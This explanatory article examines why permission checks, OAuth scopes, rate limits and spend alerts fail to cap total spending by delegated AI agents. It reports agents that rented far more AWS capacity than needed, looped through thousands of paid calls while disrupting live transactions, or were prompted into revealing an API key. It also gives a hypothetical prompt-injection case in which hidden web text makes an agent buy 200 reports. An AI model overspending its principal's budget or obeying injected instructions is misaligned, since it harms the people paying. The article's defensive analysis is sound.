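# Why existing access-control tools fail to prevent runaway spending by delegated AI agents

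## What does it mean to let an AI agent spend money, and what do access controls check?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools with little human supervision. Most current agents consist of a language model and a program around it. The model picks the next step, such as searching the web, running code or ordering a part, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks again. Many of those steps cost money. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and whose money it spends. Delegation means passing authority to act from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. This usually means handing over a credential, a secret or signed token that a service accepts as proof that the holder may make a request. Runaway spending occurs when an agent keeps using its credentials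 to spend well beyond what the principal intended.

Software has moved money without a human click for decades. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a law firm's overview, compares agentic payments to autopay. With autopay, the customer fixes the payee and the occasion in advance, whereas an agent gets a goal in ordinary language and works out the payments itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a preprint survey, traces much of the difficulty to the fact that the agent selects concrete operations as it gathers information, and that two routes to the same goal may use quite different services. The routes may also differ a good deal in price.

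Principals hand over the credential and rely on automatic controls because anyone who had to confirm each of an agent's actions would soon approve them without reading. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever draws the most clicks. That one instruction could trigger hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds.

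### Three ways to spend

A metered service charges by use. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their language models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and they count both input and output. An agent reaches these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model that steers an agent is usually metered, so the agent spends money just by working out what to do next. Web searches and database look-ups are often metered too. A single call tends to be cheap, but nobody knows its exact price until the answer is complete, because the price depends partly on the answer's length.

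A rented cloud machine, by contrast, costs money for as long as it runs, whether or not anyone uses it. *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* explains that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, starts billing for a virtual machine when it enters the running state and charges by the second, with a one-minute minimum. Stopping the machine ends that charge, but attached storage volumes and reserved internet addresses continue to cost money. A single request can therefore create a charge with no end date, which continues even if the agent crashes or loses track of what it started.

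Agents can also buy things from merchants, such as a train ticket, a dataset or a replacement part. The amount is normally fixed before payment, so purchases are the easiest of these charges to check in advance. Some agents pay through an API, while others fill in the checkout page in a web browser as a person would. South points out that these browser agents bypass the authorisation controls built into APIs and are nearly impossible to tell apart from the user.

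Some purchases can give an agent new authority. The preprint *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes agents that acquire computing power, accounts, credentials and even other agents during a task. A check on the payment alone doesn't settle whether the agent should be able to use what it bought.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Services guard their paid functions with two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation then determines what that caller may do. An employee who signs in to the payroll system passes authentication but fails authorisation if she tries to open a colleague's payslip.

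The simplest credential is the API key, a long secret string that a provider issues to a customer and that the customer's program attaches to every request. The sample request in OpenAI's *Rate limits* sends the key as a "bearer" credential. Under the IETF's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, anyone who holds a bearer token can use it without further proof. An API key works the same way, so if a researcher pastes hers into an agent's settings, the provider receives the same key whether she, the agent or a thief makes the call.

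Large cloud providers use something finer. A role, in AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, is an identity with specific permissions that provides temporary credentials, and a policy is a document that defines those permissions. An agent might take on a role whose policy allows it to start virtual machines and read one storage folder, and nothing else. AWS's *How IAM works* describes the check itself. AWS gathers the caller's identity, the action, the resource and some circumstances such as the time and the internet address, and compares them with the policies that apply. It denies requests by default, and an explicit denial anywhere outweighs any number of permissions. Conditions can narrow a policy further, to dates after a given day for instance. None of the listed inputs is the amount the caller has spent so far. (AWS calls the caller the "principal", which invites confusion: in an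 agent's case the caller is the agent, and the person who pays is someone else.)

OAuth is the common standard for giving one application limited access to an account held elsewhere. It uses tokens with scopes. A scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2021) gives the stock example of a printing service that fetches a user's photos from another site. The user approves the access and the service receives a token for the photos, so the user doesn't have to share a password. Likewise, an agent with a token scoped to a calendar can read appointments but cannot send email.

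Zhou and Zhang distinguish between permissions, grants and approvals, which everyday language often conflates. A permission is one allowed operation. A grant passes part of the user's authority to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. A spending limit, such as "up to $100 for this job", is most naturally a condition of the grant, whereas keys, roles and scopes mostly express permissions.

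### Permission, rate limit, spend alert, spend cap

Four controls turn up in almost any account that an agent can use, and people often mistake one for another.

| Control | What it measures | Can it refuse a request? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The caller, the action and the resource | Yes |
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per unit of time | Yes, until enough time has passed |
| Spend alert | Recorded spending against a threshold | No |
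| Spend cap | Recorded spending against a maximum, usually for a month | Yes, possibly after a delay |

A rate limit caps requests or tokens per unit of time, regardless of their total cost. Providers set rate limits largely to prevent abuse and share out capacity. In OpenAI's example, a customer limited to 20 requests a minute reaches that limit with 20 tiny requests, however many tokens remain in the allowance. An agent can also spend heavily while staying within its limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 400,000 output tokens a minute as the lowest standard ceiling for Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that stayed just under that ceiling for a day would generate about 576 million tokens. Rate limits also exclude some usage that costs money. Text that Anthropic's servers have cached from earlier requests does not count towards the default input limit, but Anthropic bills for it at a reduced price.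 OpenAI usually raises a customer's rate limits as the customer spends more.

A spend alert is a notice sent when recorded spending passes a threshold, and it does not stop further spending. A spend cap is a limit at which the service refuses further paid requests, possibly after a delay. OpenAI's *Spend limits* makes this distinction, but a customer could easily miss it on the settings page, where entering a "monthly spend limit" does not cut anything off until the customer also switches on "Enforce a hard limit". Even then, OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit. In *How to set organization usage limits?*, an OpenAI forum thread from before the present hard limits, a user asks what a budget is if it isn't a limit, and requests a setting under which "with maximum stupidity, I could only ever cause 10$ costs". One reply tells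 him that no such cut-off exists.

Default spending caps also vary by provider. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 on its Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale, and customers can set lower caps. A workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) at the French provider Mistral AI has no monthly cap unless someone enters one, according to the company's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*.

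When a customer reaches its tier's cap, Anthropic returns the same status code, 429, and the same error type as for a rate limit. The cap error has a different detail code and doesn't suggest a waiting time. A program that treats every 429 as a temporary rate limit will keep retrying and failing until access resumes or somebody raises the cap.

The customer can also require an agent's paid requests to pass through a gateway, a server that can refuse them before they reach the provider. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that gives each developer in a company a daily, weekly or monthly spending cap. Once a developer has passed the cap, the gateway refuses the next request.

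### Three meanings of "unauthorised charge"

If a thief finds an API key in a public code repository and uses it to run up a bill, the charge is clearly unauthorised because nobody gave the thief permission. If a principal allows an agent $100 and the agent spends $400, the right agent has used a genuine credential but spent too much. If the agent stays within its $100 but books a hotel in the wrong town, the amount is within the limit but the principal did not want the purchase. Reported losses include both theft and excessive spending by agents. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* relays practitioners' accounts of $14,000 spent in a day on stolen keys and $6,531.30 spent on machines that an agent rented.

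US consumer law limits a consumer's liability for theft, but probably not for overspending by the consumer's own agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that a consumer who gives proper notice of an unauthorised payment typically bears no more than $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card or other electronic transfer. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The regulation's text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer furnished the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an access device as a card, code or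 other means of access to the account, which seems to include card details typed into an agent's settings.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from another law firm, reads the law as presuming that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent credentials to pay, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. For credit cards the test is actual, implied or apparent authority, which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. Some doubt remains about applying the credentials rule to AI agents, because it refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. Fenwick makes the broader point that lawmakers wrote these rules around human decisions.

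Runaway spending concerns the amount an agent spends. A wrong purchase, such as the wrong hotel, is a separate problem that customers mostly resolve through returns and chargebacks, in which the card issuer reverses a payment after the customer disputes it. Credit-card law lets consumers dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, so a buyer may find it easier to back out of a bad purchase than to disown an excessive one. A spending limit does not prevent a wrong purchase that costs less than the limit.

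### One hundred dollars and five helpers

A person gives a research agent $100 to write a survey of the market for home batteries. The agent divides the work by region and starts five helper agents. Each helper pays for a language model at every step, a search engine that charges by the query, and a commercial database that charges by the record. One also rents a cloud machine to process sales figures. When one agent starts several others that work and spend at the same time, it is called fan-out.

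Authority passes down in steps. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a preprint on delegation between agents, describes such a line as a chain that begins with the human, in which each member receives its authority from the one before. It narrows the scope at every step by a simple rule:

S(helper) = S(research agent) ⊓ S(helper's role)

The symbol ⊓ stands for the overlap. Suppose the research agent is allowed to search, buy records and rent machines, and the helper's role covers searching, buying records and sending email. The helper can then search and buy records. It can't rent machines because its role doesn't include that, and it can't send email because the research agent didn't have that permission to pass on.

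The $100 is a single budget for the whole task, shared by all the helpers, not a monthly allowance. The running balance is the amount still unspent, updated with every charge, so after $40 of charges it is $60. Suppose a helper is about to make a call that could cost up to $2. A reservation sets aside that $2 before the call starts, leaving $58 for the rest of the task. If the call ends up costing $1.30, settlement replaces the reservation with the actual charge and returns the other 70 cents, which leaves $58.70.

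Without such bookkeeping, how well the limit holds depends on how quickly the overspending is detected. Enforcement delay is the time between a charge and the control blocking further charges, and overshoot is the amount spent beyond the intended limit. If the five helpers together spend $5 a minute and the control blocks them ten minutes after they pass the $100 limit, the overshoot is $50.

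## How have agents' bills run away in practice?

Four large bills reported in 2026 had two different causes. Two came from agents that overspent using credentials their principals had given them. One agent had been sent to scan a hobbyist network, and the other was working on a company's accounts. The other two bills came from thieves who got hold of access keys, one set for Amazon's cloud and one for Google's Gemini models. InfoQ treats one of the thefts and the network scan as examples of one recurring pattern. That is partly fair because the same missing limits let both kinds of bill grow, but a fix for one cause may do nothing about the other.

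### The agent that scanned a hobbyist network

DN42 is a private network on which hobbyists practise internet routing, mostly with small rented servers. In May 2026, somebody gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for a port scan of DN42. A port scan probes a network's addresses to see which services respond. The agent's credential let it rent any AWS service, with no spending limit. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident from the network's side, with long extracts from chat logs.

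The incident began on 9 May, when, according to Lan Tian's post, a user called JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the site that hosts DN42's shared code. The agent had decided to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failures. It rented five virtual machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, and added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. One of these machines alone had more bandwidth than the plan required. DN42 members thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

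The agent then made things much worse by repeatedly applying a template, a file that described all its equipment so that AWS could build it in one go. Each time, AWS built another copy, and every forgotten copy added to the bill whether or not it scanned anything.

Lan Tian recounts that some DN42 members also set out to cost the operator money, which InfoQ does not mention. Once the agent's purpose looked hostile to them, people in the chat channel tacitly agreed to waste its tokens and AWS resources. They asked it to calculate how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2¹²⁰ private addresses (about 1.3 × 10³⁶). They also tried to run up its outgoing traffic and asked for a way to opt out of the scan. At one point the agent built a website about the chat members' behaviour. The agent's own planning may therefore not account for the whole bill.

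The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to accept $1,894, or 29% of the charge. "Bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title is probably a joke, since the post is filed under "Fun" and the operator reportedly concluded that the next attempt would need a better agent. The operator's account comes from those same chat logs, which Lan Tian edited for formatting and grouped by subject.

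### The accounting agent that kept retrying

An accounting agent at a financial-services company spent about $50,000 in less than an hour, with no attacker involved. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security-response business. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive API calls and disrupted live business transactions.

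Churchill (2026), who writes for Workloft, a firm that runs its own fleet of agents, relays more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The company had told the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and had let it read and change its internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (the marker a database uses for a missing entry) and passed the record to a formatting tool, which failed. An ordinary program would typically have stopped with an error message, but the agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt set off another burst of paid calls.

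Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is about four a second, which would not look extraordinary on a busy company system. A rate limit that counted only requests could easily have let them all through, even though they cost an average of roughly $3.33 each.

A test that fed the agent damaged records might well have set off the same loop without an attacker. Churchill's claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault, because there was no adversary, therefore seems too strong. He is more convincing about the database access. If the agent had only been able to propose changes to the ledger, it could not have disrupted live transactions, but it would still have made the calls. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage to the company's records, but the company would still have faced most of the bill.

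Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill reports who stopped the agent, which provider sent the bill or how much the company finally paid. Mandiant investigates incidents professionally, which gives the case more weight than an anonymous post. But the company is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the sum.

### Two thefts

The Bedrock theft hit a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. InfoQ takes the story from a LinkedIn post by Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant. The agency had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting language models, and had reused its existing access keys. The chatbot needed only Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and the agency expected a bill of less than $100.

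The keys allowed far more than that, because they carried full access to Bedrock. In 2025 AWS had removed the switch that customers had used to enable models, so every model was available from the start. The keys were also static, so they stayed valid until somebody revoked them. Attackers extracted them from one of the agency's virtual machines and ran up $14,000 in one day on Anthropic's Claude models. As in the DN42 case, the first sign of trouble was the charge on the credit card. InfoQ does not report how much of the $14,000 the agency had to pay.

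The Gemini theft was nearly six times as large. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* relies on a Reddit post by the victim, RatonVaquero, one of three developers at a Mexican software firm. The firm usually spent about $180 a month on Gemini. Over 48 hours, somebody used its key to generate text and images with Gemini 3 Pro, running up $82,314.44 in charges. The developer found out from the bill, then deleted the key, disabled the Gemini APIs, replaced the other credentials and filed a report with the FBI.

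A Google representative indicated that the charges would probably stand, citing the company's "Shared Responsibility Model", under which customers must protect their own keys. The developer feared that the charges would bankrupt the firm. Tom's Hardware published before the dispute was settled, so the final cost is unclear. It is also unclear how careless the firm was. Several Reddit users argued that Google had changed its rules on which keys customers needed to keep secret. If so, the key may have been exposed through no fault of the firm.

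RatonVaquero complained that nothing froze the account when usage jumped to about 455 times its normal level, and asked for a spending cap on each API. Tom's Hardware lists budget alerts and limits on requests per minute or per day as the controls for business customers, but neither is a spending cap.

These two victims were small firms, but larger organisations have lost more. Criminals run language models on somebody else's account, usually to resell the access, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. Mandiant responded to several such cases in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Mandiant as saying that fraudulent charges exceeded "$100,000 in a single day" in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

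Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a trade in which one group steals access to AI models and another pools it and sells subscriptions. A service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, for which a legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe that it can make a profit only with stolen keys. One supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls with a victim's keys in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars. A thief who resells access has no reason to spend slowly, because a stolen key may stop working at any moment. Another group tested the keys it had collected with requests too small to set off the victim's security alerts.

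### Agent error or theft

Spread evenly over the time that each case took, the four bills work out as follows.

| Case | Cause | Average spending per hour | Time to spend a normal month's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | Agent error, with some provocation | About $270 | About 1 minute |
| Bedrock keys | Theft | About $580 | 1 to 1.5 minutes |
| Gemini key | Theft | About $1,700 | About 6 minutes |
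| Accounting agent | Agent error | $50,000 or more | Unknown |

For DN42, the "normal month" is the $5 server that members thought sufficient. The averages are rough, particularly for DN42, where "a day" is only how long the operator took to notice. Even so, they show that thieves do not always spend faster than faulty agents, and that a person would have had little time to step in even without the delay of up to a day in AWS's billing data.

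In both thefts, the service received a valid credential and a request that the credential allowed. As far as the published details show, the same was true of both agent errors. No control compared the next charge with the amount the owner had meant to spend. A limit on total spending would have reduced all four bills if it had taken effect in time.

The remedies for the causes overlap much less. The Bedrock thieves depended on keys that never expired, so credentials that expire after an hour would have made their work harder. The accounting agent had legitimate access, so it could have used a new credential when the old one expired. A rule that an agent must stop after three failed attempts would probably have ended the accounting loop within seconds, but it would not stop a thief who calls the model directly without running the agent's program.

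The providers' responses had little to do with who was to blame. AWS forgave most of a bill run up by an agent that the operator had deliberately allowed to act freely, whereas Google first told the victim of a theft that the charges would probably stand.

Sometimes an agent's mistake makes the theft possible. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* recounts how an attacker found an exposed control panel for an agent at METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems. The attacker prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its language model, then used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000, though that may not be what anyone paid. The agent itself had not overspent, and a limit on its own activity would not have restricted the attacker's use of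 the stolen key.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 344 verified cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which agents harmed organisations, 188 of them with no outside attacker. The cases include deleted databases and service outages as well as runaway API spending, so the total is weak evidence of how often bills run away. Cyera is a data-security company that sells protection against such incidents.

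### A catalogue of 63 overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists 63 confirmed overruns found in public bug reports for 21 software projects used to build agents. It quotes the original report for each overrun. Khan also offers his own tool to prevent some of them.

Khan started with projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that were written in Python, TypeScript or Rust, carried a tag such as "ai-agent" and had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks). To qualify, a project also had to offer a setting for budgets, costs or token limits, or have a fault report whose title mentioned a cost overrun or runaway spending. He then searched the fault reports of the 21 projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He kept a report if it stated a loss or a jump in token use, if it described how the failure happened, or if a project maintainer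 acknowledged the broader problem.

Khan searched in two rounds. In one, keyword queries returned about 950 candidates, a language model filtered them for relevance to cost, and Khan read those that remained, keeping about 8% of the original candidates. In the other, he searched by hand and kept about 83% of what he found. He dates both rounds to the summer and autumn of 2025 and credits them with 109 of the rows in the catalogue, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 rows he assigns to 2026.

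The full catalogue has 110 rows, and 47 of them are not confirmed overruns. In 28 a maintainer acknowledged that the software lacked a working budget control, 14 are requests for such a control, and five are mixed or borderline. Khan sorts all 110 by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Rows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
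| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control at all | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out through delegation | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently lost | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops are the same kind of failure as the accounting agent's, on a smaller scale. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lost $235 in four days to a loop in compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation so the model can continue. Poor visibility means the software reports usage wrongly or not at all, so a developer may believe a job is cheap until the invoice arrives.

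Growing context is a less obvious cause of runaway bills. Context is the text that a model receives with each request. If an agent sends its whole history at every step, the user pays for the early steps again each time. In one report, a component meant to track an agent's work sent up to two million tokens in a single call. Trimming the history would reduce the bill, but a maintainer of the agent library smolagents said his team had decided against it because it "would introduce silent errors".

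Khan notes that maintainers often fixed reported bugs quickly, sometimes on the same day, but he found no overrun that anyone had prevented before a user paid for it. The quick fixes are informative, but the absence of prevented overruns is not, because people seldom file bug reports about money they did not lose.

### How far the catalogue can be trusted

A second person, who had not seen the catalogue before, labelled the rows independently of Khan. Khan reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts the matches two people would produce by chance:

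κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The two raters gave the same label in 101 of 113 comparisons, or 89.4%. Given how often each label occurs, chance would have produced about 35% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or roughly 0.84, which is high. Khan's exact figure is 0.837.

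However, the raters' labels do not quite confirm the headline figure of 63 confirmed overruns. The raters used four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request. Khan separately divided the rows into 63 confirmed overruns, 28 acknowledged gaps, 14 requests and five borderline cases, and he says that this division cannot be read off the labels. The two bug labels, for instance, cover 82 rows rather than 63. He concedes that the line between a confirmed failure and a feature request is the weakest part of his scheme, and he rests his main claims on all 110 rows.

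Kappa drops to 0.44 for the mechanisms, which is only moderate agreement. The raters agreed well on poor cost visibility (0.78), so the count of 22 rows there is fairly reliable. The counts of 27 retry loops and 11 cases of fan-out are less reliable, because an agent that starts five helpers, each of which retries a failed call, could reasonably go under either heading. Khan calls the whole division into mechanisms exploratory.

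Even perfect agreement would not show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for their budget controls or complaints about cost, and then searched them for words associated with overspending. Statisticians call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means looking for cases where the outcome has already occurred. He also left out closed commercial platforms and projects that do not work in English. The yearly counts rise from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but they don't establish a trend, because the number of agent projects and users grew over the same period.

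Khan tried to reduce the problem by checking a separate group of 20 popular agent projects, chosen by number of stars and not filtered for cost complaints. Twelve had at least one report that met his criteria, so the failures are probably not limited to the 21 projects he began with. But he labelled this group by himself, and he had read only the title and first comment of more than half of the qualifying reports. The count also doesn't measure how often overspending happens, because a project that overspends once in a million runs counts as much as one that overspends every week.

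The catalogue is biased towards small losses and the news reports towards large ones. The largest single loss that Khan records is about $2,150, roughly a third of the original DN42 bill. Developers use GitHub to get software repaired, so they report even small losses there if these point to a bug, whereas journalists and security firms pick out bills that will startle people. People also repeat stories of large losses on little evidence. Those of a $47,000 agent loop and a $1.6 million weekend would need a named victim, an invoice or an investigator's report to support an argument. To estimate how often agents overspend, a researcher would need to know how many runs stayed within budget and how many did not, and model providers, cloud companies and their larger customers are best placed to count both.

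## Why can every request pass its permission check while the total runs away?

A permission check that accepted the first of the accounting agent's 15,000 paid calls would have had no reason to refuse the last, because none of the facts that such a check compares had changed. AWS's check is typical. A definition from NIST, the US standards agency, which *Reflection of Federal Data Protection Standards on Cloud Governance* (2024) quotes, lists essentially the same inputs. As a function, the check looks like this:

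permit(caller, action, resource, conditions) = allow or deny

The conditions are present ones, such as the time of day. A budget check also needs the price of the next charge and the history of earlier ones:

allow if (sum of earlier charges) + (next charge) ≤ limit

### A thousand calls at a dollar each

Suppose an agent is allowed to buy records from a commercial database at $1 each. Its principal wants to spend no more than $100, but a fault makes the agent request 1,000 records, one at a time. The caller, action and resource are the same each time, so the permission function approves every request and the principal owes $1,000. Under the budget function, the service accepts the first 100 requests, which bring the total to exactly $100, and refuses the other 900 because each would take the total to $101.

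Stricter permissions don't help much. A ceiling of $2 per call still allows all 1,000 of the $1 calls. A token that expires after an hour stops only a slow agent, since an agent making ten calls a second would finish in under two minutes. If a check keeps no record of earlier calls and allows a $1 call once, it will allow that call as often as the agent makes it, as long as the conditions stay the same.

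The preprint *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) writes both kinds of check as short rules for a team that transfers credits. The "stateless" rule reads only the request and denies any transfer of more than 10 credits. The "stateful" rule adds the requested amount to the team's spending over the past 24 hours and denies the transfer if the sum exceeds the team's limit. The stateful rule works only if somebody keeps an accurate record of that spending, and most of the preprint is about how to do that.

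*Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, a 2024 conference paper by Cao, Meng and colleagues, reports that the authorisation protocols in wide use are all stateless, meaning the server decides from the data in the current request. Providers keep counts for rate limits and spend caps, but they generally keep them separately from the permission check, and the counts cover a minute or a month rather than a task.

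### What the standards can express

An OAuth scope names a kind of access, but not the details of a request. *Beyond OAuth*, a preprint by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes an operator, which is a tool such as "transfer", from an operation, which is the tool together with its details, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. If a user tells an agent to pay Bob $100, the bank can check only whether the agent has permission to make transfers. It doesn't learn what amount and payee the user specified, or that one transfer was enough. Sharma and colleagues simulated calls with altered amounts and recipients, and every one passed the scope check, which follows almost by definition because a scope doesn't specify an amount.

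*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), a proposed internet standard, extends OAuth to let an application attach structured details to its request for access. One example is a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A. The application sends the amount, the currency and the payee's name and account to the authorisation server, which shows them to the user and asks for consent. If the user agrees, the server issues a token tied to those details and makes the details available to the service that will carry out the payment.

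The signature on a token can prove that the user agreed to €123.50, but the token does not change when the money moves. If an agent presents the same token again, the payment service must check its own records to find that it has already paid. Lodderstedt and colleagues define common fields for locations, actions, data types, identifiers and privileges, but leave amounts and any rule for adding them up to whoever designs the API. A designer could define a field for a $100 task budget, but after $60 of purchases the token would still show $100, and only the service's records would show that $40 remained.

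Cao and colleagues class the extension as stateless for this reason. Sharma and colleagues object instead that each payment needs its own authorisation. An agent that makes hundreds of small paid calls would send its user hundreds of consent screens.

A follow-up proposal, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), would add a standard error for requests whose authorisation details are insufficient. The service could include details that would be sufficient, which the application could then use in a new request. A service could also use this error to report that a budget had run out, but it would have to keep the count itself.

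Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting language models to outside software. Its current rules, in the July revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), make authorisation optional. Tool servers that agents reach over the web should follow a subset of OAuth, while those that run on the user's own machine should take credentials from their environment, often an API key in a settings file. A web server that requires tokens must check that each one was issued for it. The rules cover scopes in detail but contain no field for a price, an amount or a balance.

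The protocol's rules include a procedure for obtaining more permissions. If a token lacks a scope that a request needs, the server should return an error listing the missing scopes. An agent acting for a user should then request a new token covering both the old and new scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports the protocol, explains that long tasks may need further privileges as new information turns up. An agent's permissions can therefore grow during a task, while its remaining budget should shrink. Under the same rules, an agent should retry only a few times after an authorisation failure, but there is no such limit on successful requests, which are the ones that cost money.

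### Valid credentials and somebody else's instructions

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its valid authority because of someone else's input. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites the article and applies the idea to agent software. The preprint *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case, in which a compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file in that directory as the destination. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file.

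Checking the compiler's identity would not have helped, because the program was the compiler and it had permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Suppose the agent researching home batteries opens a web page with hidden text telling any visiting agent to buy the site's $5 report separately for each of 200 regions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the payment service receives 200 requests, each with a genuine credential, a permitted action and an ordinary price. An agent that planned badly could send exactly the same requests. The service receives neither the web page nor the agent's plan, so it cannot tell whether the requests result from an attack, a mistake, or a principal who really wants 200 reports.

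Language models are especially prone to this because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever sends them an instruction. One agent can therefore get another to do something the first lacks permission to do, just by asking.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that strangers can send instructions to an agent through an email inbox it has permission to read. The review recommends that each permission check combine a record of who passed authority to whom with a record of where the text behind the request came from. A company might be able to do that for its own tools, but an outside database vendor would rarely have either record.

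The review also names "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement while the agent is running. Surapani and colleagues seem to mean mostly information flow, where many permitted reads can together reveal too much. Spending raises the same problem, because individually acceptable payments can add up to an unacceptable total.

Stronger credentials make stolen tokens harder to use, but they don't limit total spending. The preprint *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested tokens tied to a private key, which are useless to a thief who copies only the token. All eight planned tests came out as intended, including those for a stolen token, a replayed proof and an attempted action outside the token's scope. Such tokens might well have prevented some of the thefts described earlier. But a misled agent still has its private key and will sign the bad request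 itself. None of the eight tests measured the total cost of a series of valid requests.

A running balance would limit the loss to whatever remained of the budget, although it would not detect the malicious page either. With $100 left, the agent could buy 20 of the 200 reports, so the principal would lose $100 instead of $1,000. The payment service would not have to judge anyone's intentions, which is an advantage over defences that try to recognise an attack.

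### Could existing permissions have prevented the cloud bills?

Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who publicised the Bedrock theft, argues that AWS customers already have what they need. InfoQ quotes his summary as "Guardrails first, autonomy second." His main tool is the service control policy, a rule that an organisation sets for its accounts and that nobody in those accounts can override. A company would give each agent its own account and forbid large machines there. InfoQ also recommends forbidding any language models that the job doesn't need, and it concludes that these controls would have blocked the calls behind both the DN42 scan and the Bedrock theft.

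A rule against large machines would have stopped the DN42 agent at its first attempt. AWS would have refused the request before any charge arose, so late billing data wouldn't have mattered.

With a limit on the number of machines as well, the policy puts a ceiling on the hourly cost:

hourly cost ≤ permitted number of machines × highest permitted price per hour

As a hypothetical example, if small machines cost $0.05 an hour and the agent may run up to 20 of them, it can spend at most $1 an hour on machines. If it could rent large machines at $2 an hour, 20 would cost $40 an hour. At $1 an hour, a day like the DN42 operator's would have cost $24, excluding load balancers and other extras, rather than $6,531.30.

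The table shows how long a $100 task budget would last at these prices, with a language model that costs one cent per call.

| What the agent runs | Cost per hour | Time to spend $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 small machines | $1 | 100 hours |
| 20 large machines | $40 | 2.5 hours |
| 500 small machines, with no limit on the number | $25 | 4 hours |
| 10 calls a second to a permitted model | $360 | About 17 minutes |

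Even in the best case, spending eventually exceeds the budget because the policy doesn't limit how long machines may run. Twenty forgotten small machines pass $100 after about four days and reach $720 in a 30-day month.

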